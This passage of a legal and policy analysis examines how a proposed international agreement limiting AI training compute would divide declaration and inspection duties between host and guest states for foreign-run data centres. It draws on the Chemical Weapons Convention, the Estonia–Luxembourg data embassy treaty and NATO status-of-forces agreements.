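Control can also change hands in a crisis, so an AI agreement would need to require notice whenever a host took over the machines, and it would need a rule for seizures. After Russia seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, a test based only on control would have made Russia responsible for reporting the fuel, but the IAEA kept working under its agreement with Ukraine. The parties to an AI agreement could state that declaring chips gives a government no legal claim to them, but they might still prefer not to register an occupier.

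### Finding out who is in control

The main practical objection is that location is much easier to observe than control. In December 2025 Ukraine's president said that Russia was moving its nuclear-capable Oreshnik missile to Belarus, but did not say where. Researchers used mostly satellite images to identify a former airfield five kilometres from the Russian border as the likely site, and published their findings within days (Lewis 2025, *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*). They could not have learned from satellite images whether Lukashenko's veto was real.

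Control of a data centre would be even harder to observe. It depends on contracts, administrator passwords and whose orders the staff would follow. An operator could transfer control to another country by changing a few accounts, and a state that wanted to hide its role could send its instructions through a subsidiary. The law of state responsibility has its own test of "effective control" over conduct, which can also be hard to prove.

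The best reply is that inspectors would not have to discover who was in control if the agreement required a state to claim control and prove it. Each cluster's entry in the register could name the controlling state and carry that state's signature. If no state signed, the host would be responsible by default, which would give it a strong reason to settle which state was in control before any chips arrived.

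Inspectors could then test the claim by starting a harmless job and asking the named state to have it stopped without the host's help. They could also check whether a large job would start without that state's approval. A guest that failed either test would lose its place on the register, and the host would have to answer for the chips until another state took over.

Technology could make a state's claim to control more reliable, as it did for nuclear weapons. American politicians who visited NATO bases in 1960 worried that allied crews could use American bombs without permission. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe, so that control no longer depended mainly on guards. Similarly, a chip could require a code from the controlling state before joining a large training run.

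Scher and colleagues want the parties to develop tamper-resistant monitoring mechanisms on the chips. Until these exist, their plan relies on inspectors with continuing physical access. The mechanisms would first have to detect whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one. That would help enforce a limit on training but would not identify the government behind a job, so the parties would also need the coded approvals.

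The tests and locks would not prove that a state was willing to use its control. A guest state could promptly stop a harmless job while inspectors watched, then approve a forbidden one after they left. But the register would at least show which state had accepted the duty to stop the forbidden job.

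## The case for both states, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's host-state rules

An agreement could make both states responsible for the same site, giving each the duties it is able to perform. The guest, which can demand the operator's logs, would declare the chips and answer the inspectors' questions. The host, which can watch the site from outside, would report that the site exists and let the inspectors into the country.

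The closest working model is the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997. Its parties must declare and destroy their chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check that they do. Unlike the NPT and the model safeguards agreement, the convention has explicit rules for one state's facilities on another state's territory.

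### Owning the weapons and controlling the place

Article I makes a state responsible for the chemical weapons it "owns or possesses", wherever they are, and for any in a place under its jurisdiction or control, whoever owns them.

The second test is about places because the negotiators couldn't agree on a test about objects, according to the American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. The older Biological Weapons Convention applies to weapons that are themselves under a state's jurisdiction or control. The CWC's negotiators disagreed about whether a state "controls" a chemical agent developed by a company abroad that the state partly owns. Control over a place has a more settled meaning in international law. An AI agreement would face the same dispute if a partly state-owned company ran a hub abroad, and it could avoid it by also testing control over places.

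On the American reading, the places under a state's jurisdiction include its own territory, ships and aircraft registered there, and "in certain cases, the territory of another State". The places under its control include its military bases and government facilities abroad, and territory it occupies. A Private Hub would easily count as under the guest state's control, because the guest government runs it. An Extended Hub might be one of the "certain cases", since the guest's law applies inside, but the analysis doesn't list those cases. A Virtual Hub would be Saudi Arabia's responsibility alone.

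The host would still have jurisdiction over a Private Hub because the hub is on its territory. Article I alone would therefore make both states responsible for everything in the building, without dividing the work between them.

### Two reports on the same weapons

OPCW's *Article III* divides the duty to declare chemical weapons between the state that owns them and the state that hosts them, and gives each new party 30 days to make its declarations. If one party kept chemical weapons at a base on another party's territory, the owner would have to give their precise location, total quantity and a detailed inventory. The host would leave them out of its own inventory and report them separately, as another state's weapons. Article III divides declarations of chemical weapons factories in the same way.

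Under Part IV(A) of the convention's Verification Annex (online as OPCW's *Declarations*), the host's report must contain the same information as the owner's. Both must give the weight of each chemical, a site diagram showing the bunkers, and the number and size of the munitions. The host is responsible for arranging with the other state to get the declarations to the OPCW. If it can't, it must give its reasons, even if it knows nothing about what the base contains.

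An AI agreement couldn't copy Article III word for word. The separate report covers only weapons that another state owns and possesses, in a place under another state's jurisdiction or control. In a Private Hub, the guest government would probably own the chips. In an Extended Hub, a company would normally own them, so the separate report would not cover them and the host would have to file the whole inventory. Drafters who wanted the guest to file it would need a different test, such as whether a hub agreement had put the site under the guest's law.

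### An inspection with two governments

The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, to give the Verification Annex its full title, defines the "Host State" as the state on whose territory another party's inspectable facilities lie. That other party is the "inspected State Party". The Verification Annex then divides the work of an inspection between them:

1. Both states review the list of proposed inspectors in advance, and either can reject a name. Once a state knows that an inspection is coming, it can no longer ask for anyone's removal from the team.
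2. The OPCW notifies both governments at the same time. The inspected state must acknowledge the notice within an hour.
3. The host lets the team into the country immediately, ensures its safe passage, and helps it to reach the site within 12 hours of its arrival.
4. Officials of the inspected state can escort the team. The host can send its own escorts too, "if appropriate".
5. At the site, the inspected state exercises the rights and carries out the duties of the party under inspection. Its representatives can watch everything the inspectors do and sit in on interviews, and they must clear up ambiguities. The host provides whatever support the team needs to do its work on time.
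6. The inspectors finish their report within ten days and give it to the inspected state, which can add comments before the OPCW's director-general receives it. The annex does not provide a copy for the host.

These rules would fix two problems in the MIRI draft, which leaves unclear which state approves the inspectors and makes the host alone responsible for access. The CWC requires both states to approve the inspectors. Under its rules, Saudi Arabia would be responsible for getting the inspectors from the airport to the gate, and the guest state for letting them in. Saudi Arabia could do this without breaking a promise to keep its own officials out.

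The annex doesn't define "if appropriate", and a guest that had negotiated immunity from Saudi officials would argue that a Saudi escort was never appropriate inside the hub. The hub agreement could easily settle this.

### When one of the two states has not joined

The Verification Annex also covers sites where only one of the two states is a party. The table applies its rules to an enclave.

| Who has joined | Guest's duties | Host's duties |
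|---|---|---|
| Both states | Those of the inspected state | To let inspectors in and support them |
| Only the guest | Those of the inspected state, and to get the host to accept the inspectors | None |
| Only the host | None | To take the measures required of both states |

If only the guest state were responsible, no state would answer for a site whose guest had not joined. Under the rule in the last row, the host fills this gap by taking on both roles in an inspection. Article III fills it for declarations by requiring a party to report another state's weapons on its territory, whether or not that state has joined.

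However, when only one of the two states has joined the Convention, that state must take "all necessary measures" to get the inspectors in. If it fails, it only has to demonstrate that it took those measures. A host could produce letters asking the guest for access and argue that it had complied, even though no inspector had been admitted. The other parties could reply that cutting off the electricity was also a necessary measure, but the annex isn't that specific. An AI agreement could avoid this dispute by making access for inspectors a condition of hosting.

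### The weapons Japan abandoned in China

The longest test of shared duties under the convention is in China, where Japanese forces left large numbers of chemical weapons during the Second World War. Separate rules cover abandoned weapons, so the case is evidence about dividing duties between two states, not about the host-state rules. The weapons have killed or injured more than 2,000 people since the war, according to *OPCW's visit to China offers an objective view* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

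China must declare the weapons on its territory, and Japan must declare those it left there. On the American reading, each state also has a full and separate duty to destroy them, even if the other does nothing. But the annex puts most of the burden on Japan, which must supply the money, technology, experts and facilities, while China must cooperate. Japan accepted this in a 1999 memorandum with China. China's ambassador to the OPCW says in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation* (Shen, 2026) that the work takes place on Chinese soil because China agreed to a Japanese request.

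When China reports a new find of shells, Japan's foreign ministry surveys the site to confirm what they are, and the Cabinet Office then digs them up, according to the Cabinet Office. In Guangzhou, China reported a find in fiscal 2024 and the digging began in January 2026. OPCW inspectors verify the destruction. They carried out seven inspections between the Executive Council's sessions of October 2025 and March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

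By the end of March 2026, Japan had recovered 183,241 items and destroyed 149,378 of them, or 82 per cent, according to a progress report that the Cabinet Office published in June. It had spent about 587 billion yen. Japan did more than half of the destruction in the last three fiscal years, after a large plant opened at Haerbaling in Jilin province, the biggest burial site. Destroying the remaining 33,863 items would take about 13 months at the latest rate of about 31,000 a year, and crews are still recovering more.

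Nobody knows how many weapons are still in the ground. The declared figure for Haerbaling is 300,000 to 400,000, but after years of digging, Japan's Cabinet Office estimates the true number at somewhat over 100,000. About 100,000 had been recovered there by March 2026. If the Japanese estimate is right, two governments and an international agency have worked for years with a declared figure at least double the real one.

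Sources differ even on the number of declared items. The OPCW gave 174,417 for the end of January 2026, while Japan's ambassador gave 183,133 for the end of February (Michii, 2026, *Statement*). A reporting lag may explain the difference, since the teams at Haerbaling were digging until January. Both sources give the same number of items destroyed, which is the figure that inspectors verify.

The original deadline was April 2007. The OPCW extended it to 2012 and then approved new plans in 2012, 2017 and 2022. China counts four missed deadlines. The current plan runs to the end of 2027, and Japan intends to finish destroying the Haerbaling weapons that November. Other sites will almost certainly take longer. At Liaoyuan, two underground tanks hold 74 tonnes of chemical agent mixed with lime, according to Japan's Cabinet Office, and full-scale recovery there will not start before 2027. The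 two governments did not agree on a plan with estimates of the work for three more sites until May 2026.

The governments disagree about why the destruction is taking so long. At the OPCW's annual conference in November 2026, the Chinese delegation said that Japan had cut its budget for the work by 22 per cent that year, according to Xinhua's *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026). The cut followed a record year in which Japan spent 58 billion yen, according to the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office also reports that Japan had planned to finish destroying some of the weapons at Xinzhou in 2025 but could not obtain the land. Japan found a site in Taiyuan instead and now expects to finish there in 2027. More money might not have prevented this delay, but the Cabinet Office doesn't explain why the land was unavailable.

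Shared duties have worked in China in the sense that most of the weapons found so far have been destroyed. It helps that the convention names the state that has to pay. China can raise the missed deadlines at the OPCW every year as Japan's failure, even though China also has a legal duty to destroy the weapons. China has a strong reason to keep raising them, because the weapons injure its own people. The host of a profitable data centre would have much less reason to complain about the foreign state using it.

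### A two-line register entry

For an enclave, the CWC's approach could be reduced to a register entry with two lines, one from each state. The following illustration, which does not appear in any AI proposal, uses a German Extended Hub in Saudi Arabia with 20,000 H100s.

| | Germany's line (guest) | Saudi Arabia's line (host) |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Name, coordinates and boundary | Name, coordinates and boundary |
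| Legal basis | The hub agreement | The hub agreement |
| Chips | 20,000 H100s, with serial numbers and connections | Left blank |
| Power | Expected maximum of 28 megawatts | Grid connection of 30 megawatts |
| Training | Advance reports of large runs | Left blank |
| Updates | Every 90 days | When the site opens, closes or gets more power |

Germany would file the full declaration. Saudi Arabia would file a notice that the site existed, with its location and power supply. The agency running the agreement would match the two filings. Only Germany's would state the number of chips, so nobody would count the same chips twice.

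The power supply gives the agency a rough check on the number of chips:

$$N_{\max} \approx \frac{P}{w}$$

Here $P$ is the power available to the site and $w$ is the power each chip needs, including its share of cooling and other equipment. For an H100, $w$ is roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so a 30-megawatt connection could run about 21,400 H100s, which is close to the German figure. If Saudi Arabia had reported 60 megawatts, the site would have enough power for another 21,400, and the agency would ask Germany what the extra power was for.

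The check has a serious weakness, because newer chips do more computation with the same electricity. If the operator replaced the H100s with chips twice as efficient, the same 30 megawatts could power the equivalent of almost 43,000 H100s, and nothing on the Saudi line would change. Matching the lines would expose an undeclared building or a large extension, but the agency would need inspectors to discover a chip swap.

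A missing filing would also be informative. If only the Saudi notice arrived, the agency would know where the site was and could ask Germany for the declaration. If only the German declaration arrived, Saudi Arabia would have to explain why it had not reported a 30-megawatt data centre on its own territory. A useful addition, suggested by Part IV(A) of the Verification Annex, would require a host to tell the agency why its guest had not filed.

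This works only if at least one of the states is honest. If each state forgot to report one site in ten, and did so independently, both would miss the same site only one time in a hundred. But a host and guest that wanted a secret hub would agree to leave it out of both their declarations, so comparing the two would not reveal it. The other parties would have to rely on satellite images and challenge inspections.

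### Whether two responsible states are worse than one

When two states share a duty, neither may perform it. Each can assume that the other is dealing with the problem, or claim afterwards that it assumed so. The word "jurisdiction" in the MIRI draft would allow this. An opponent of shared duties could also point to Xinzhou, where Japan had to destroy the weapons but needed land in China to do it, and the work was delayed by two years without either government admitting fault.

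The two-line entry is less exposed to this problem than one general duty on both states to declare, because neither state has to wait for the other. Saudi Arabia knows where the data centre is and how much electricity it gets, so it can file its notice whatever Germany does. Germany can get the serial numbers from the operator without Saudi help. The two lines also differ in content, so neither government could claim that it had expected the other to file on its behalf.

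Responsibility for inspections is harder to divide, because the team needs the host state to let it into the country and the guest state to let it into the data center. If the team arrived a day late, each government could blame the other. The CWC's time limits would help, because the agency would know when the team landed and when it reached the gate, and could tell which government had delayed it. A day's delay is long enough for a large cluster to finish a forbidden training run, so the parties to an AI agreement might want a limit shorter than 12 hours.

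### What the host would find out

A guest may also want to keep what it runs secret from the host. Germany might worry that Saudi officials would learn which chips a German company used, how it connected them, or when it was about to train a new model. A guest that used a Private Hub for intelligence work would worry more.

The host's line would give Saudi Arabia no new information, because it already knows the location and the power supply. The guest's line would go only to the agency, which could send Saudi Arabia a receipt confirming that Germany had filed. An AI agreement would have to depart from the CWC here, because the CWC requires the host's report to contain the full inventory, which would give Saudi Arabia the details Germany wanted to keep from it. With the guest's line going only to the agency, Saudi Arabia could no longer check Germany's figures against its own customs records,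 though it could give those records to the agency to compare.

The CWC's inspection rules do more to protect a guest state's secrets. The inspection report is confidential and goes first to the inspected state. If the inspectors find signs of a violation, though, the director-general has to inform the Executive Council, where the host may have a seat. The host's escorts might also see more than the guest would like, and the guest could insist that they wait outside. The CWC separately limits what the inspectors themselves may see, through negotiated restrictions on access.

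The guest would still have to trust the agency to keep its information secure. In March 2026 the OPCW's director-general reported that the organisation had blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails since the Executive Council's previous session, and that some attacks were sophisticated enough to expose confidential information if they succeeded. A register of the world's largest AI clusters, with serial numbers and network layouts, would be at least as attractive to hackers. The agency could reduce the damage from a leak by holding only the totals and leaving the detailed lists with the guest for inspectors to read during visits, but it would then have less to match against the host's line between visits.

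## Whether a data embassy's inviolability keeps inspectors out

Whichever state declares the chips in an enclave, inspectors will sometimes have to check the declaration inside the building. A host that has promised not to enter can bring inspectors to the site but can't admit them on its own. If France refused to open a hub near Riyadh to inspectors, Saudi Arabia would answer for the refusal under a host-state rule, and France would under a guest-state rule. How often this would happen depends on what the host has promised.

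### What Luxembourg promised Estonia

The best guide is the treaty on Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg, the *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (Chambre des Députés, 2017). Article 3 makes the premises inviolable and exempts them from search, requisition and seizure by a court (attachment or execution). No Luxembourg official, "whether administrative, judicial, military or police", may enter without the approval of Estonia's authorised representative. The agreement presumes approval in a fire or another emergency that requires immediate protective measures.

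Article 22 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which protects ordinary embassies, is the obvious model, but it has no exception for fires. The presumed approval is closer to the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which lets a host assume consent in a fire or similar disaster. The table compares both conventions with the summary of Saudi Private Hub terms in *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* (O'Connell and Singh, 2025).

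| | Estonia–Luxembourg agreement | Vienna Convention | Saudi Private Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry by host officials | Only with Estonia's approval | Only with the head of mission's consent | Only in emergencies |
| What counts as an emergency | Fire and other dangers to safety | No exception | Fires, floods, national emergencies, cybersecurity threats |
| Equipment | Immune from all legal process | Immune from search and seizure | As the bilateral treaty provides |
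| Stored data | Inviolable, as state archives | Inviolable, as mission archives | Inviolable |
| Staff | No immunity | Immunity for diplomats | Immunity for appointed staff |

A host in Luxembourg's position probably could not argue successfully that it had never promised to keep out inspectors from an international agency. Read literally, Article 3 of the Estonian agreement restricts only people who exercise public authority for Luxembourg, which such inspectors do not. But Article 4 obliges Luxembourg to protect the premises against "any intrusion", and Luxembourg's government, in its memorandum to the Chambre des Députés, interpreted Article 3 as excluding everyone whom Estonia had not authorised.

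Estonia's data embassy agreement with Luxembourg presumably gives it an easy way to admit an inspector. Luxembourg must provide access to Estonia's authorised representative, and Estonia chooses who that is.

Misuse of the premises doesn't clearly end their protection. Under Article 7, Estonia must not use them in a way that conflicts with the agreement's purpose or with other rules of international law. But *Diplomatic Law Reimagined?* (Shrivastava and Lakra, 2024) points out that the agreement does not specify the consequences of a breach. Ordinary embassies keep their protection even after serious abuse. In April 1984, someone inside the Libyan embassy in London shot dead a police officer, Yvonne Fletcher. The police surrounded the building for more than a week but did not go in. Britain broke off relations with Libya, and officers searched the embassy only after its occupants had left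 the country.

### Whether the Vienna Convention covers a data centre

If the Vienna Convention protected data embassies directly, the guest state could rely on a treaty that nearly every state has joined and that makes no exception for emergencies. The host and guest governments can rewrite the protection if it comes only from their bilateral agreement.

Some descriptions suggest the stronger protection by calling the data embassy Estonian territory, though even a real embassy is not foreign territory. Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* describes the aim as "a corner of Estonian sovereign territory in cyberspace". A 2019 article by Nikolai Rice, excerpted in EDRM's *Data Embassies* (2022), called the facility "Estonian sovereign diplomatic territory within Luxembourg". Early lawyers treated embassies as foreign soil, but the modern convention abandoned that idea, according to an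 article on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law. An embassy now has immunities because it needs them to do its work.

The main reason to doubt that the convention covers a data centre is that it protects premises "used for the purposes of the mission". The purposes it lists include representing the sending state and negotiating with the host, and Shrivastava and Lakra argue that storing data is not among them. They also cite the legal scholar Sierzputowski's point that the convention's negotiators never considered such a facility. Sierzputowski still finds the convention useful as guidance for analysing the Estonian agreement, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *How data embassies can promote data security for all*.

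Both governments took the narrower view. Luxembourg's government told parliament in a memorandum that the data centre was not legally an embassy and that the convention did not apply to the agreement. In a 2018 statement reproduced by EDRM, the Estonian parliament said a separate agreement was necessary because the data embassy "is not a diplomatic mission". The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) also places these arrangements outside existing diplomatic law.

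A guest would also struggle to claim embassy status later. Equatorial Guinea declared a building in Paris part of its embassy, and France objected. In *Immunities and Criminal Proceedings* (2020), the International Court of Justice found that the building had never gained that status. A host that agreed to a data centre but not to an embassy could object in the same way.

The view that only the bilateral agreement protects a data embassy is therefore much stronger, at least for a separate data centre. But Shrivastava and Lakra cite the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, for the view that the convention protects hardware on the premises of a real embassy. Three eight-chip H100 servers would fit in an embassy basement and count as a covered cluster under the MIRI draft. At 40 per cent of peak speed, however, they would need more than three years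 to reach the draft's training limit of $10^{24}$ operations, so computers in embassy basements are not a pressing problem.

### Which Saudi hubs would have a shield

Private Hubs would have the clearest protection in the Saudi draft. That protection could go further than what Luxembourg gave Estonia's data embassy, which included no immunities for individuals. A Private Hub's staff could have legal immunity, so Saudi Arabia might be unable to make them answer an inspector's questions even outside the building.

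Singh describes an Extended Hub's privileges as "limited" and short of full diplomatic protection, a narrower reading than Al Tamimi & Company's. Whether Saudi officials can enter a company's server hall could therefore vary from one hub agreement to the next.

A Virtual Hub may have no protection from inspection. Clyde & Co note that a hub's protections depend partly on whether the foreign state has a bilateral agreement. If the hub is unprotected, Saudi Arabia could presumably order the provider to let inspectors in to count the chips.

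Inspectors might still need a German court order to read a German customer's training code, but Singh expects that providers will have to keep detailed records and be ready for audits. If those records included how many chips each customer used and for how many hours, inspectors could estimate the size of a training run without reading the code.

### Twenty-four hours to open the door

Suppose France has a Private Hub near Riyadh with 20,000 H100s, and its treaty with Saudi Arabia copies Article 3 of the Estonian agreement. Saudi Arabia receives notice of a challenge inspection and, under the access clause in the MIRI draft, has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. It issues visas and brings them to the gate the same day, but the French representative refuses to open it.

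Meanwhile, the chips could keep running. If the operator started a new training run when the notice arrived, the run would reach $10^{24}$ operations at about 8 p.m. on Tuesday.

The Estonian agreement has no procedure this fast. Disputes go to three arbitrators. Each side has two months to appoint one, and either can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to fill any vacancy after three months. Ending the agreement takes 24 months. Even after it ends, Luxembourg may hand the equipment and archives only to Estonia's representative.

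Saudi Arabia could try to invoke the emergency exception by arguing that a forbidden training run is a danger to safety, as anyone who believes superintelligence could kill everyone would agree. But the Estonian agreement presumes approval for urgent protective measures such as putting out a fire, which is different from reading a company's logs. The Saudi draft may allow more, since Singh lists cybersecurity threats as grounds for access. A guest state would probably insist on defining that term narrowly before signing.

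### Which treaty comes first

Article 30 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties deals with conflicts of this kind. France and the United States have never joined the convention, but governments and courts treat much of it as customary law. Article 30 covers successive treaties on "the same subject matter", and France could argue that a treaty about a building's immunity and a treaty about AI training are on different subjects. A broader reading makes more sense here, because Saudi Arabia can't both keep its promise to France and meet the inspection deadline.

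**If both states have joined the AI agreement**, the answer depends on which treaty came later. If France and Saudi Arabia concluded their hub treaty in 2027 and the AI agreement in 2029, the hub treaty would apply only as far as it was compatible with the AI agreement. France would lose its right to refuse entry to inspectors. The rest of the hub treaty would still apply, so Saudi officials would still have to wait outside.

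If the AI agreement came first, the later hub treaty would prevail between France and Saudi Arabia. But Japan, which had not signed the hub treaty, could still hold Saudi Arabia to the 24-hour deadline. Japan could also object to the hub treaty, because Article 41 of the 1969 convention bars two parties from changing a multilateral treaty between themselves in a way that interferes with the other parties' rights.

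**Only the host has joined the AI agreement.** This is the hardest case, because Article 30 gives neither treaty priority. Saudi Arabia owes France the protection promised in the hub treaty and owes Japan the access promised in the AI agreement. It is responsible to whichever state it breaks its promise to. Ending the hub treaty might not help in time, because a Private Hub's privileges could outlast it.

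**Only the guest state has joined the agreement.** No treaties conflict, but inspectors may still be unable to get in. The MIRI draft requires the country where the site is to grant access, and Saudi Arabia, the host, would not be bound by it. France could invite the inspectors and name them as its authorised representatives. Under a treaty like Estonia's, Saudi Arabia might then have to let them reach the building. It could still refuse them visas, because Estonia's treaty gives individuals no right to enter the host country.

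Even when the law clearly favours the inspectors, they may be unable to get in. Saudi police might claim a right to force entry for them, but France would almost certainly dispute it, which would cause a diplomatic crisis and leave the inspection unfinished. It would be much better to agree on access before anyone installs the chips.

### Consent in the hub agreement

The simplest remedy is for the guest to consent to inspections when it signs the hub agreement. The Estonian agreement already contains advance consent for emergencies. A similar clause could cover inspectors under a named AI agreement, set a deadline for admitting them, and keep host officials outside. Host countries gave advance consent to missile inspections under a 1987 treaty.

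The clause would work even if the guest had not joined the AI agreement, so it is the best remedy for the hardest case, where only the host has joined.

Adding the clause to an existing agreement would be slower. Estonia and Luxembourg can amend theirs by mutual consent, but an amendment takes effect only thirty days after both have completed their constitutional procedures. The Estonian parliament approved the original agreement eight months after it was signed. Saudi Arabia could avoid this delay by putting the requirement in its hub law before it signs any agreements.

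Nighat (2026), in *Data embassies*, notes that these arrangements have no standard legal model, so each pair of states has to negotiate its own terms on oversight and access. A standard text could make inspection clauses more common. Participants in the Davos session summarised by Digital Watch discussed a framework that would serve as a "Vienna Convention for digital embassies" and spare countries long bilateral negotiations. The World Economic Forum's resulting framework recommends independent audits and AI safety evaluations but does not provide for inspectors under an arms-control treaty.

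Consent to enter is not enough if inspectors can't read the records. The Forum's principles allow end-to-end encryption without giving keys to an intermediary, and the Tony Blair Institute advises guest states never to delegate control of encryption, access or auditing to the host. This is sensible advice for protecting a population register, but in an AI hub it could leave inspectors unable to find out what 20,000 chips had been used for. The guest would also have to promise to provide the logs and staff who could decrypt them.

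Normally only the host could enforce that promise, and if France broke it, Saudi Arabia might say nothing to keep a good tenant. The AI agreement could therefore require hosts to report any refusal to admit inspectors.

### A clause that puts the AI agreement first

The AI agreement could also state that it prevails over any earlier or later agreement between its parties. This would remove the arguments about the treaties' dates and whether they cover the same subject. Parties could also promise not to sign hub agreements that conflict with it.

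A priority clause in the AI agreement can't bind a guest state that hasn't joined that agreement. The hub treaty itself would then need a clause making it subject to the AI agreement, and the guest would have to sign the treaty with that clause in it.

The best-known clause of this type is Article 103 of the United Nations Charter, under which members' duties under the Charter prevail over their duties under other treaties. If the Security Council made a binding demand for access to a hub, both host and guest would have to comply, even if neither had joined the AI agreement. This might work against a small guest state without powerful allies, but not against an American, Chinese or French hub, because each of those countries could veto the demand.

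### Managed access

A guest may have secrets that have nothing to do with breaking the agreement, such as a model worth billions of dollars. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this through managed access, which lets the state under inspection hide secrets that inspectors don't need to see. The state can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, limit chemical tests to whether a listed chemical is present, and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing it has hidden breaks the convention.

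Random selection would work well for counting chips. If a fraction $f$ of the racks contained undeclared chips and inspectors opened $n$ racks of their choice, their chance of finding at least one bad rack would be about

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If 5 per cent of the racks held undeclared chips, opening 60 at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of those racks, and the guest could keep the rest shut. But if the guest had put all the undeclared chips in three racks out of a thousand, opening 60 would probably miss them.

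Checking for a forbidden training run is harder than checking for a nerve agent, which a chemical test can detect without revealing a company's other products. There is no similarly simple test for a training run, and logging off the computers would hide what the inspectors had come to check. They could ask for a summary of jobs by size, then choose a few short stretches of recorded work and have the operator repeat them on site, so that no code would leave the building. If the results matched, the records of those stretches would probably be genuine. The sample would miss any run that the operator had left out of the records, so the inspectors would also have to compare the total recorded work with the number of chips and the electricity the chips had used.

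The chemical rules are also too slow. A state under challenge inspection can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them inside the site. In that time, the 20,000 H100s in the French hub could finish three runs at the MIRI draft's limit. The rules have had little testing, since no party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

The inspection perimeter would also need attention. The convention's Verification Annex lets the inspected state propose an alternative to the perimeter the requesting state asked for, and that state and the inspectors then negotiate a final one. A Saudi hub could be one section of a larger building, with Saudi law applying on one side of a wall and French law on the other. Inspectors would want to see both sides to check for cables running through the wall, so both governments would have to take part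 in the negotiation.

### Checks from outside the walls

If the guest still refused, the other parties would have to rely on what they could learn without entering, sometimes with the host's help.

| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | The most computing the site could have done | Which jobs the chips ran |
| Heat | Whether the cooling system is running, even if the site has its own generators | The type of chip |
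| Satellite images | New buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | Anything happening inside |
| Records of chip deliveries | How many chips should be there | Chips that arrived unrecorded, or how anyone used them |

Electricity use can sometimes rule out a forbidden run. The least energy that a run of $C$ operations could need is

$$E_{\min} = \frac{C}{p} \times w$$

where, as before, $p$ is a chip's peak speed and $w$ the power it needs. For $10^{24}$ operations on H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, this comes to about 390 megawatt-hours. A real run would need more, because chips never work at their peak speed all the time. A server room drawing 100 kilowatts would take more than five months to use that much, so regular meter readings would be enough to clear it. A 30-megawatt hub would use it in 13 hours, and its meter readings would prove almost nothing.

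The pattern of electricity use could also help the parties decide whether to request an inspection. Demand from ordinary customers tends to rise and fall with the time of day, while a large training run can keep thousands of chips busy around the clock. The pattern could not prove a violation, because a lawful job might also run all night, and an operator could run meaningless work to disguise the pattern.

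The hub treaty could limit some of these checks. Luxembourg must not restrict the data embassy's communications or compromise their confidentiality, so a host with the same duties probably couldn't monitor a hub's network traffic. The host could still read its own electricity meter outside the hub. Cutting off the power to make the hub admit inspectors would be riskier, since Luxembourg has to provide Estonia's premises "in full working condition".

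Delivery records could miss chips that arrive in a diplomatic bag. The Estonian agreement gives the data embassy's official communications the same treatment as a diplomatic mission's, including the use of diplomatic couriers. Under the Vienna Convention, a host may not open or detain a diplomatic bag, which can hold articles for official use as well as documents and has no size limit. A guest government could claim that chips for its own data centre were for official use and bring them in without a customs inspection. Hub agreements could prevent this by requiring AI chips to clear customs as ordinary cargo, with their serial numbers on the paperwork.

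## How foreign military bases were opened to inspectors

In 1987, the United States and its allies had to work out how Soviet officers could inspect American missile bases in Western Europe. Inspectors going to a base in Belgium needed visas from Belgium and permission from the United States to enter the base. Inspectors at a French data centre in Saudi Arabia would likewise need Saudi visas and French permission to enter. The allies already had rules that divided authority over foreign troops, but they had to write new ones for inspectors.

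### Which state tries a soldier

A status-of-forces agreement divides legal authority over foreign troops between the state that sends them and the host. NATO's members signed theirs in London on 19 June 1951 (British edition: Foreign Office, *Agreement regarding the Status of Forces*, 1955). Under Article II, the troops, their civilian staff and their families must respect the host's law, and the sending state must take steps to make sure they do.

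Article VII deals with crimes. If only one state's law forbids an act, that state has exclusive jurisdiction. An American airman in Germany who goes absent without leave breaks American military law but not German law, so only the United States can try him. If both states' laws forbid the act, jurisdiction is concurrent, and one state has the "primary right", meaning it decides first whether to prosecute. The sending state has this right when the offence arises from official duty or harms only its own property, security or people. The host has it in all other cases.

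Suppose the airman drives recklessly and injures a German cyclist, which is a crime under both countries' laws. The United States has the primary right to try him if he was delivering supplies for the base, but Germany has it if he was on his way to a bar on his day off. The state without the primary right can ask the other to give it up, and the other must give the request "sympathetic consideration". Each must help the other collect evidence.

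Compensation follows a different rule. For the on-duty accident, the cyclist would claim from Germany under German law, as if a German soldier had hit her. Germany would pay her and then recover 75 per cent from the United States. On a €100,000 claim, it would recover €75,000, leaving Germany to bear €25,000.

Much depends on what counts as official duty, which Article VII doesn't define. An arbitrator settles disputes over this in compensation claims, but Article VII has no such procedure for criminal trials. An AI agreement could have the same weakness if it made the guest responsible for training runs inside a hub and the host for everything outside. Someone would have to decide which state was responsible for a run that used both the hub's chips and Saudi chips next door.

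### German officials on an American base

The 1951 agreement lets a foreign force police its own bases and leaves many details to later agreements. Germany's 1959 supplementary agreement (available on Overheid.nl, a Dutch government website) is much more specific about who may enter them. Under Article 53, German law applies to the use of a base, except to the force's internal affairs when they have no foreseeable effect on neighbours or the public.

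German federal, state and local officials can enter a foreign force's base after giving notice if their work requires it. In an emergency, the force must let them in at once. The force decides whether to accompany them. The two sides cooperate on many subjects, including fire safety, industrial inspection, electricity supply and telecommunications. However, access is always subject to military security, in particular the "inviolability of classified areas, equipment and documents". If the two sides disagree about a visit, higher authorities take up the matter.

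The German agreement also has an unusual rule on permits. If German law requires a permit for something on the base, German officials apply for it on the force's behalf. The force must obey the decision, but Germany can't enforce it.

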